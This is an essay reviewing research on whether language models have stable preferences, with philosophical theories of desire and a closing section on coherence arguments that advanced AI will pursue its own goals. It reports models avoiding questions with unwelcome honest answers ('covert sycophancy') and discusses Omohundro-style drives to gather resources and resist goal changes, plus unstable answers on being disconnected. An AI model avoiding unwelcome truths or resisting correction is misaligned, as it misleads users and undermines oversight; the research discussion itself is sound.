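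In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues had first let models write about anything they liked, and 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about subjects such as memory or attention. Another model then wrote questions that might prompt similar essays, and the researchers mixed 20 of them with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions, which the researchers call "leisure", to every type of real question. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models.

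What models wrote freely agreed with what they chose when forced. This is a good sign of a lasting disposition, because the two methods have little in common. But a model that tends to write musings about memory may pick a question because it calls for the kind of text the model produces most readily. The choice could then reflect a writing habit rather than a desire for leisure.

The strongest effects were again aversions. If two questions were otherwise evenly matched, the model would choose one about 14 per cent of the time if an honest answer to it would be unwelcome to the asker. Obscenity would cut a question's chance to about 6 or 7 per cent. A question that allowed a very helpful answer would be chosen over one that didn't about 76 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids saying something unpleasant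 by picking a different question rather than by flattering the user.

They also found that preferences were stronger in more capable models. For each pair, they estimated how far a model's choice was from 50–50 after removing the effect of position. This distance correlated with capability at 0.51 for the Quora questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. That is better evidence of firmer preferences than the fall in cycles, which partly reflected position bias. This bias led Llama 3.3 70B to favour the first of two professional tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Among models that didn't reason, the average bias was large enough to settle a choice between two equally attractive tasks about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent among those that did.

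These results favour the noise reading for models that clearly prefer some kinds of task, with position as a systematic source of error. They don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's results, because Wang and colleagues recorded which task a model chose, while Zhou and Ackerman recorded how well it did a task it had been given. Similarly, a person who dislikes filing and avoids it might not file more carefully when the proceeds go to a good cause.

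Requiring the models to do the task they chose may also matter less than it seems, because they named their choice on the first line, before doing any of the work. Letting a model abandon a dull list after ten items and switch to writing metaphors would show more about its preferences than having it choose once at the start.

### Why stated and revealed preferences come apart

People's choices often differ from what they say they prefer, and researchers have reported a similar gap in models. *Mind the Gap* shows that the size of this gap depends partly on which answers a model is allowed to give. The researchers took 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles. They asked 24 models, in five different wordings, which of two values should take priority, and ranked the values by how often each won.

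To get a second ranking, based on the models' choices, the researchers gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had labelled the values that each action served, and a value gained points whenever a model chose an action that served it. The more closely the two rankings match, the more closely the model's choices follow its stated values. With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings can have a correlation of up to about 0.5 by chance. By that standard, Llama 3.1 405B's choices did not detectably match the values it stated when it had to give a preference, but they clearly matched the values it stated when it could answer neutrally.

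When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, versions of Mistral's 8B model gave one almost every time, so there was no reliable ranking to compare. The same model can therefore seem to contradict its stated values, act on them, or have no ranking, depending on which questions allow neutral answers.

The better match supports the noise reading for values that a model ranks firmly when it isn't forced to choose. The neutral answers to the dilemmas are harder to interpret. If the context-relative reading is right, a model should answer "depends" less often once it knows the situation, and the dilemmas describe the situation in detail. Models that still wouldn't choose may have no preference, or may have learned to be cautious about moral questions.

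The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and told it to follow that order. This should have helped if the models had simply failed to take their stated values into account. Instead, it made many models' behavior match their rankings less closely, including every Claude model tested. But the instruction said that a higher-ranked value must always win, even when very little of it was at stake. A person who ranks honesty above kindness wouldn't always put honesty first when commenting on a friend's haircut.

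Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated preferences with their medical decisions. They asked models how likely it was that a patient had a disease, and separately whether they would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they worked out how bad each model seemed to consider a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the models directly how bad they considered each of these.

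Suppose the chance of disease is 10 per cent, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is 0.9 for diagnosing the disease and 0.4 for ruling it out, so a model with these penalties should rule it out. If the model's stated penalty for a missed disease is 10, the expected penalty for ruling it out is 1, and the model should defer. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched those implied by each set of penalties.

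| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the models' decisions. That doesn't explain why the costs GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched its decisions so poorly. Picking one of the three options at random would have matched its decisions a third of the time.

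The inferred costs also changed with the prompt, although the models decided fairly consistently under each one. When Yamin and colleagues gave the models their own probability estimates from another conversation, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Seeing its own estimate gives a model no obvious reason to change how it weighs a missed disease against a deferral. The models also shifted in a consistent direction, so random error can't explain the change. The absence reading fits this result best, at least for the costs.

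Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, suggest another reason for the gap: a model may have a preference but act on it poorly. They had models play three games in which one player's gain can harm the group, such as deciding how much to contribute to a shared fund. A model that cares about the other players may still take too much if it thinks only one round ahead. The researchers therefore estimated each model's preferences together with its mistakes, such as short-sighted planning or a habit of repeating its last move.

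Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played three games, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the other two. This favours the context-relative reading, with the models having preferences that hold across games but differ from those the tests elicit. However, the prompts also gave the models one of 24 personas, some of which included instructions to care about the environment, for instance. A model that followed the same persona in all three games would behave similarly in each without having a preference of its own. Running the games without personas would show how much of the similarity remains.

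## What do theories of desire conclude from each pattern?

The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment ranked outcomes consistently but wrote no better when a favourite outcome was at stake. Whether such a model wants anything depends partly on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. The same behaviour can therefore show a desire on one theory but not on another.

### Three theories of desire

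Dispositionalism is the view that a desire is a set of tendencies to act. On its simplest version, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter, because she tends to act in a way that produces a stutter, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many dispositionalists avoid this awkward result by bringing in beliefs. On their version, Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she thinks will get her one, such as going to the fridge, going to the shop or asking a friend. Her desire explains why she is disposed to do all of these different things.

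Interpretationism is the view that a system has the desires that best explain its behaviour. It doesn't require any particular internal process, and even very simple creatures can have desires, as Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). Daniel Dennett proposed a well-known version, which Frankish applies to chatbots in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires, and check whether it does that. This must tell us more than we could learn by treating the system as a physical object or as a device built for a purpose. The desires we attribute to it should be no more specific than the predictions require. A thermostat may want to keep something at a certain level, but it can't tell rooms from boilers, so we shouldn't credit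 it with a desire about rooms.

Representationalism holds that a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the right part in causing behaviour. On this view, a model's standing desire about taxes would be something in its weights that produces such a state whenever taxes come up.

Some philosophers also tie desire to pleasure or other conscious experience. On their theories, whether a model has desires would depend on whether it feels anything, and none of the patterns below is evidence about that.

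Most of the experiments measured preferences, which are not quite desires. Someone who would rather lose a finger than a hand wants to lose neither. A ranking shows which of two outcomes a model favours, but on all three theories, the model wants that outcome only if some further condition is met. The table shows what each theory implies about four patterns.

| Pattern | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism | Representationalism |
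|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flip only between near-tied options | Compatible with stable desires of similar strength | Compatible, but gives no reason to ascribe a fine-grained ranking | Compatible if one internal state lies behind the ranking |
| Answers flip with option order on important questions | A habit, unless a leaning survives averaging over both orders | No desire on the subject if position predicts the answers better | Open until researchers look inside the model |
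| A coherent ranking doesn't motivate | A borderline case at best | Probably a judgement about what is better | The state lacks part of the causal role of a desire |
| An internal direction is stable but answers vary | Not enough | Not enough | A desire only if the direction scores the same options highly and usually guides the choice |

### Answers that flip only on close calls

On an action-based theory, one desire is stronger than another if the person is disposed to act on it when they could satisfy either but not both and all else is equal. All else is seldom equal, so a man who likes tea slightly more than coffee may still pour himself coffee because that pot is nearer. This doesn't show that he has no preference. Similarly, a model that always chooses $10,000 over a car, but whose choice depends on the order of the options at $3,000, may have a stable preference that is weak near that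 amount.

The theories differ about the tied pair. An interpretationist has no reason to say that the model slightly prefers the car to $3,000 if that claim doesn't improve any prediction, and can simply say that the model values the car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. A representationalist could hold that the model favours the car by a tiny margin because its activations give the car a slightly higher score, even if this never shows in its choices.

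This pattern is therefore compatible with a standing desire on all of the theories, but it isn't sufficient for one, because a model that sorted pairs of cities by population would also make most of its mistakes on close calls.

### Answers that flip with option order

A model that picks whichever option comes first resembles the woman with the stutter. It has a reliable tendency, so on the simplest version of dispositionalism it would count as wanting to pick the first option. On the version that includes beliefs, the model would also have to expect that picking the first option will bring about some outcome, and there is usually no sign of such an expectation.

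An interpretationist would compare explanations of the model's answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about taxes, each with the options in both orders, for 200 answers in total. On 30 questions the model picks the higher-tax option both times, and on the other 70 it picks whichever option comes first.

| Explanation | Answers it predicts correctly, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The model wants higher taxes | 130 |
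| The model picks the first option | 170 |
| The model wants higher taxes on the 30 questions and otherwise picks the first option | 200 |

Position alone predicts the model's answers better than the desire alone, and the two combined predict them best. But anyone can match the answers perfectly by listing exceptions to the position pattern after seeing them. The combination would explain the answers if the researcher could say in advance which questions will be exceptions, for example those about the very highest incomes. An interpretationist could then credit the model with a narrow desire about very high incomes, although position decided most of its answers.

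Order effects count against a desire much more clearly when the model distinguishes the options sharply in other tests but still chooses by position. If a man's choice between saving one stranger and saving ten depended on which he heard about first, we would doubt that he cared about lives. But a question that is important to people may still be a close call for the model, and then a changed answer is no stronger evidence against a desire than a changed answer about a car.

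A representationalist can't tell from the answers alone whether the model has a desire. An internal state might favour one option but be outweighed by a stronger bias towards whichever option is listed first. However, one of Friedman and Duede's conditions for an internal state to count as a belief is that the system typically uses it to produce its output. If desires must meet the same condition, Qwen3 4B's representation of short-term and long-term options fails it, since the model distinguished them almost perfectly but chose largely by position.

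### Rankings that do not motivate

Under the refined version of dispositionalism, a model that wants pandas to survive, and believes that a better essay will help them, should be disposed to write a better essay. Since the essays in Zhou and Ackerman's study didn't improve, either the models didn't believe that better essays would help or they lacked part of the disposition.

The models may still have had the other tendencies typical of a desire. Answering a question is an action, and in Slama and colleagues' experiments the models' rankings closely matched the advice they gave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that a creature with some but not all of the tendencies typical of a belief is a borderline case of a believer. If desire works the same way, a model whose ranking affects its advice but not its effort is a borderline case of wanting the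 outcomes it ranks highly. Schwitzgebel's list of tendencies includes conscious experiences, so he might consider the model further from a clear case of wanting them.

Interpretationists have to consider a rival explanation, that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written without wanting anything. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this idea can account for a good deal of new text, but that it has trouble when a model invents a name for something nobody has named before, which suggests that the model intends to refer to that thing. The library idea can explain a ranking of outcomes without this difficulty. People have written many sentences implying that it is better to save sixty lives than one, and a model could rank outcomes accordingly without aiming at any of them. Until the ranking also predicts what the model does to bring about the outcomes it ranks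 highest, its answers can be explained as well by a judgment that those outcomes are better as by a desire for them.

Some philosophers hold that to want something is to believe it is good, so they would count the judgement as enough for a desire. But their theory is appealing partly because such beliefs seem to move people to act, and these rankings mostly didn't lead to action.

Representationalists would ask what the state behind the ranking causes. If it affects only answers to comparisons, it lacks the main effect of a desire, which is to produce action. On a more lenient theory, a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, even if it fails to. The state could then be a desire if training had shaped it to bring about the outcomes it represents. But developers reward models for good answers, not for rescuing pandas, so the state's function is more likely to be producing acceptable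 answers.

### Stable directions and variable answers

The theories disagree most about this pattern. For interpretationists, a direction in the activations matters only if it helps explain what the model does. Most dispositionalists would largely agree, though some also count tendencies to think in certain ways.

Representationalism gives the most support for attributing a desire here, but a standing desire would require the same options to score highly across conversations. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma reflects how much the current character favours a task, so the scores along it change with the character.

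Gemma's ranking of tasks was steady when it acted as the default Assistant, so a representationalist could reasonably say that in this role it has something close to standing preferences among tasks. There is no comparable evidence of standing preferences on political questions where a model reverses its answer.

### The argument from instability

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have them. We ascribe a desire to someone because it shows how many different actions serve one goal. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. They think the problem also affects representationalism, because an internal state that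 doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts may not count as a belief. Still, they expect representationalists to find the question easier, since researchers can inspect a model's internal workings completely.

The argument is strongest for the survey answers that reverse when "view" replaces "thoughts". It is weaker for clear comparisons, where models mostly make the same choice however the question is worded. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies that they think deserve further development.

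### Is each conversation a separate agent?

One reply is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. If you ask a model to write poetry on Monday and play chess on Tuesday, the chess player wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. Its moves make sense as ways to win, and Monday's poems aren't evidence against its desire to win. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-desires.

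The reply works well when the prompt sets a goal, and it may even allow for a kind of standing desire. A coding agent that spends three hours on an app still has the goal of finishing it while fixing one small bug. If the user closes the laptop and returns on Monday, the saved conversation will lead the model to resume the work, though the model computed nothing over the weekend. Only the text of the conversation lasts, as with the party planner in the simulated town.

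Treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own desires works less well for a question about values, which doesn't tell the model what to want. Suppose someone asks whether the rich should pay more tax, gets a yes, regenerates the reply and gets a no. The two conversations were identical until the answers began, so the two agents could only have acquired their opposite desires while answering. The desires therefore can't explain the answers. They might explain later behaviour, if the agent that said yes goes on to defend higher taxes and recommend them in a budget. It might not do so, since the characters in Kovač and colleagues' experiment drifted towards a shared profile as their chats got longer.

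The larger problem is that the reply gives up standing desires, the ones that persist across conversations. If Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent are different, each agent's desires last no longer than its own conversation, so no single agent wanted lower taxes all week. A defender might accept this, since an agent doesn't have to exist for long. But then the reply shows only that instability is compatible with short-lived desires, and it leaves open whether language models have standing ones.

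This view also doesn't explain why models gave closely matching rankings in Slama and colleagues' separate conversations about donations. If every conversation creates a new agent, thousands of agents happened to share the same tastes. The obvious explanation is that they share weights that produce those tastes each time. For preferences this steady, there was less instability to explain, and the evidence doesn't require giving up lasting dispositions.

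### Is there one steady aim beneath the answers?

The other reply is that the behaviour is not really unstable. A model may have one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things to different people. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the changing answers would then be evidence of lying, and show only that what the model says differs from what it believes.

This reply would preserve a standing desire, and it fits the finding that models give progressives and conservatives different answers. But it can't explain all the variation, since Kimi K2.5 moved away from users' stated opinions and many models change their answers when only the order of the options changes.

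Even if the reply were right, it would show only that the model has a standing desire for approval, not one about tax. The suggestion that the model is lying also assumes it has a hidden view to misrepresent. Gilg and colleagues looked for a single set of preferences underlying Gemma's and Qwen's characters and found no sign of one.

Frankish thinks a chatbot has a more modest steady aim, which is only to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. A chess computer makes its moves because it wants to play chess, not because it enjoys winning. In the same way, a chatbot produces its sentences to make good moves in its game,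 not to inform, advise or persuade anyone.

Frankish applies Dennett's method of ascribing to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and persuade one another because they depend on cooperation. A language model has no needs that informing someone would meet. Frankish grants it a vast number of beliefs but only one goal, and concludes that it is "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that it has almost no desires.

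The chat game explains prompt sensitivity well. The rule about truth favours one answer when someone asks where the novelist Balzac married, but several answers are acceptable when someone asks whether the rich should pay more tax, and a player with no stake in taxes could give any of them. Frankish's account thus amounts to the absence reading for most stated values, plus one standing desire that stays the same in every conversation.

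Frankish's chat-game account has more trouble when models regularly favour one acceptable move over another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most models chose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Either option would have been a good move in the chat game, so a desire to play the game doesn't predict the choice. If a dislike of tedium does predict it, Dennett's standard gives us some reason to ascribe that dislike to the models. Frankish could reply that the pattern is a by-product of training, like a chess program's tendency to favour a certain opening.

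Frankish also argues that people aren't merely playing the chat game, because their words belong to a much larger pattern of non-linguistic behaviour that makes sense only if they have many desires. The chatbots he was writing about clearly lacked such behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents now break a goal into parts, edit files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Such an agent does more than talk, and we would struggle to predict its behaviour without mentioning its goal. But the goal usually comes from the user's instructions, so a defender of Frankish's account could treat it as one more rule of the chat game for that session.

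### Does training produce only shallow dispositions?

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues instead that behaviour varies with the prompt because post-training on human preferences gives models shallow dispositions. He calls them shallow because post-training makes the unwanted tendencies learned in pretraining harder to bring out with ordinary prompts, but doesn't remove them. Post-training also teaches the model how to respond to particular kinds of prompt, and this carries over better to similar prompts than to unfamiliar ones.

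A prompt can therefore activate two conflicting dispositions, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Millière thinks the prompt's wording and framing determine which one the model acts on. A person in a similar conflict can stop and weigh the two considerations, though people under pressure often don't. Millière thinks that training models to reason before answering hasn't solved the problem, because the concerns they write down may have little effect on their final answers.

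GPT-4o's answers about saving lives look like a case of this, because whether it favoured some countries or treated them all equally depended on the answer format.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite Millière's argument as a difficulty for interpretationists. If a model's apparent goals are a patchwork of dispositions from pretraining, post-training and the prompt, they may not form a set of desires coherent enough to explain its behaviour. Millière frames the problem in terms of behaviour to avoid taking a position on whether models have values. His argument concerns norms such as honesty and harmlessness, and doesn't show that every preference among outcomes is equally fragile.

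A patchwork can also contain desires. Someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake has conflicting dispositions, and passing a bakery window may determine which one she acts on. We still credit her with both desires, because the other one shows up elsewhere, perhaps as regret or a smaller lunch. Dispositionalists could look for similar evidence in models. If GPT-4o's concern for equal treatment is a desire, it should show up in other ways when the format forces a choice, for example in how the model justifies the choice or divides a budget afterwards. If it appears only when "No preference" is an option, it is closer to a habit attached to that format.

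### How much stability is enough?

No theory specifies how many dispositions a desire requires, or across how many circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe dispositionalism as requiring a suitable set of dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances, but "suitable" and "variety" are vague. Many philosophers hold that a desire needs only enough of the typical features, such as tendencies to act, to pay attention and to be pleased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "enough" is often a somewhat vague condition.

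| Theory | What has to stay the same | What may vary | What has no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | A tendency to act for the outcome in different ways and situations | Actions, when a stronger desire or an obstacle gets in the way | How many situations |
| Interpretationism | A pattern that makes the system's behaviour predictable | Individual answers | How much better the predictions must be |
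| Representationalism | An internal state and its part in producing choices | Wording, and actions when another state wins | How often the state must guide the choice |

Interpretationism comes closest to a usable standard, because it compares explanations. Dennett requires behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the beliefs and desires we ascribe. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices reliably, but those choices were all answers to similar questions. To meet the "voluminously" condition, the same utilities would also have to predict what GPT-4o writes, advises and does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes.

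Representationalists require more uniformity. Besides use, Friedman and Duede's conditions for belief include accuracy, coherence with related states and occurrence across the different domains in which the system has such states. Accuracy doesn't apply to desires, since they aren't true or false, but the other conditions could. If they do, a probe that works on coding tasks but fails on political ones has found at most part of what representationalists are looking for.

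The theories also differ in how much behavior can fluctuate without a change in desire. A sleepy parent may do less for a child but want the child's welfare as much as ever. This case is difficult for a theory that identifies a desire with a single tendency to act, because that tendency has weakened. On a theory that relies on several features, the desire can stay the same while one of its effects weakens. A model could then keep a preference that has little influence under one answer format, provided the preference appears under most others, which tests that use only one format can't show.

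## Does incoherence weaken arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own?

A model that changes its view on taxes when two options swap places seems unlikely to have a plan of its own. But a well-known argument in AI safety predicts that AI systems will lose such inconsistencies as they become more capable, and that this will leave them with fixed aims. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early version, and the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explained much of the reasoning behind it. The argument has four steps:

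1. Someone can exploit an agent with incoherent preferences, by offering it trades that it accepts one by one and that add up to a sure loss.
2. Highly capable agents will not leave themselves open to this, so they will have coherent preferences.
3. An agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising a utility function.
4. Agents that maximise a utility function tend to gather resources, protect themselves and resist changes to their goals.

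The last step follows because some things help with almost any goal. A system built to collect stamps could collect more of them with more money and computers. If someone changed its goal to collecting coins, it would end up with fewer stamps, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro calls the tendencies to acquire resources and protect current goals "drives", and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers counteract them. He also expects AI systems to carry out much of step 2 themselves, by clarifying their goals as they improve their own design.

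### A money pump

Yudkowsky illustrates step 1 with a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the customer has a slice of mushroom pizza and $10, and will pay a cent to swap any slice for one they like better.

| Trade | Slice given up | Slice received | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Mushroom | $10.00 |
| 1 | Mushroom | Pineapple | $9.99 |
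| 2 | Pineapple | Onion | $9.98 |
| 3 | Onion | Mushroom | $9.97 |

Each trade gives the customer a slice they prefer, but after three trades they have the slice they started with and three cents less. After 333 rounds they have one cent left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Step 2 is the different claim that capable AI systems won't have such preferences.

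Prompt sensitivity could make a language model exploitable even without a preference cycle. Imagine a purchasing agent that leans towards supplier A when asked for its "view" and towards supplier B when asked for its "opinion". A broker who writes the messages and charges $20 per switch could make it switch ten times and collect $200. The agent could protect itself by keeping a record and refusing to pay to return to a supplier it had just left, but a chat model that starts afresh in each conversation has no such record.

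Incoherence can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Unless the administrator pays roughly the same price per life everywhere, moving money from one use to another would save more people. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the price a model put on a life depended on what it was writing. If a model would pay up to $1 million per life in one document and $1.9 million in another, moving the last $1.9 million from the second budget to the first could save nearly two people instead of one.

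### What do the coherence theorems prove?

Step 3 relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in its place. The fourth, continuity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and prefers having B for certain to some other gamble between them.

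Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem doesn't mention exploitation. He checks the other theorems that writers on AI safety cite and finds that none of them connects exploitation to all four conditions:

- Savage's theorem also starts from conditions on preferences. It differs mainly in that it works out an agent's probabilities from its preferences.
- Dutch book arguments show that a bettor whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They constrain what the bettor believes, not what the bettor wants.
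- The complete class theorem does concern strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever happens, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

The argument then has to rely on money pumps, and Thornley argues that money-pump arguments for completeness fail. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she valued them equally, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer the egg. If she still can't choose, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

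Someone could try to exploit the gap by offering her two swaps, first the album for her egg and a dollar, then the egg alone for the album. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she loses a dollar. She can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule protects her from every money pump aimed at completeness. It also never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. An AI system that followed the rule could avoid exploitation without acting as if it had a utility function. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to such a system.

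The title of Thornley's essay is stronger than his argument needs. Yudkowsky describes coherence theorems loosely, as results showing that an agent which avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour must have a matching kind of coherence, and the hospital example fits that description. Thornley's objection does apply to the four-step argument, which needs all four conditions at once. It may apply to language models in particular, since the models in *Mind the Gap* often answered "Depends" when they could. The objection doesn't show that step 4 is false, because an AI system that can't compare eggs with albums may still strongly prefer more money to less.

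### Would a capable system bother to become coherent?

Bales (2025) similarly argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the closest thing to a money pump argument for continuity shows only that an agent that violates it might pay a fixed price, say a penny, to avoid a risk of disaster, however small the risk. That may be unwise, but it is not a sure loss.

He mainly disputes step 2. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet cycles, even though they face fierce competition. Either nobody exploits these cycles much or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone would have to know them, want to exploit them and be able to offer the right trades. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which coherent preferences don't protect against.

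Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. Developers could instead teach a system about finance, which might protect it better for the same effort. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation unless the system describes the world coarsely. A system may even have its own reasons to keep cyclic preferences. If an AI with the pizza customer's preferences built a successor that no longer preferred mushroom to onion, the successor would pay to swap mushroom for onion, which the original likes less.

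Bales concludes that competition would at most push AI systems towards coherence, mainly in situations they often meet. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a powerful AI's remaining flaws would probably be too subtle for people to notice, so it would look coherent to us. The hospital example gives another reason to expect some pressure towards coherence, because inconsistent prices lead the administrator to save fewer lives even if nobody exploits the inconsistency. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace likewise defends the argument as describing a force rather than a guarantee.

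Bales also argues that step 3 predicts nothing without further assumptions about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the pizza customer, like Broome's Maurice, can escape the cycle by redescribing the options. The customer might value pineapple most at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that.

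The same freedom affects step 4. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* points out that a utility function can cover an agent's own actions as well as the resources it ends up with. A trading system could have a utility function that values both profit and never deceiving a client, so it wouldn't have a reason to deceive clients whenever doing so was profitable.

### Do smarter systems behave less coherently?

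Those objections would stand even if today's models were perfectly consistent. The inconsistencies found in models bear mostly on step 2. That step is a prediction about more capable systems, so one inconsistent model is not a counterexample, and the trend across models matters more. Mazeika and colleagues found that models come closer to expected utility as they become more capable, which supports step 2. In the ladder experiment, however, larger models were not reliably more coherent, which is evidence against a steady rise in coherence.

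Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that people are the smartest animals, and that they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also thought that when language models misbehave, they usually do something badly thought out that depends on minor details of the prompt, and are almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

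He tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew, who had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them together listed 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour. They didn't know his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

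Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and lists several weaknesses. The six people who ranked coherence disagreed widely. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of any plan, so a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone because more of its behavior puzzles us. As evidence on step 2, the survey shows only what a small group of scientists believed in 2023.

### Measuring the hot mess

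*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, replaced the rankings with measurements. The team gave models each task at least 30 times and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, as when a model always chooses the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes.

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

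They tried several measures of error and got similar results. The table shows one of the simplest, the Brier score, for four imaginary models answering a question with four options, of which A is right. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one, so a wrong answer scores 2 and a right one scores 0.

| Answers over many attempts | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
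|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A 10% of the time, B 90% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is by far the best and has the highest incoherence, because its few errors are nearly all lapses from the right answer. A high score therefore means that a model's mistakes don't repeat, however rare they are, and not that the model is erratic overall.

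The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, the MMLU exam and 500 software repairs, scored by the tests the repaired code passed. The team also asked safety questions, such as whether a model wants to survive.

Their firmest result is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions a coding agent took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The quirk in the table comes from changes in accuracy, so it doesn't explain this difference. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

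When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the prompt never changed. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, so it shows how unstable a stated value can be but may not be typical.

The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, incoherence fell as Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, and Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Part of any rise could come from the arithmetic in the table. If a model that always gave the same wrong answer starts getting the question right 40 per cent of the time, it has improved, but its incoherence has risen from 0 to 40 per cent.

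The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster as size increased, which means the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

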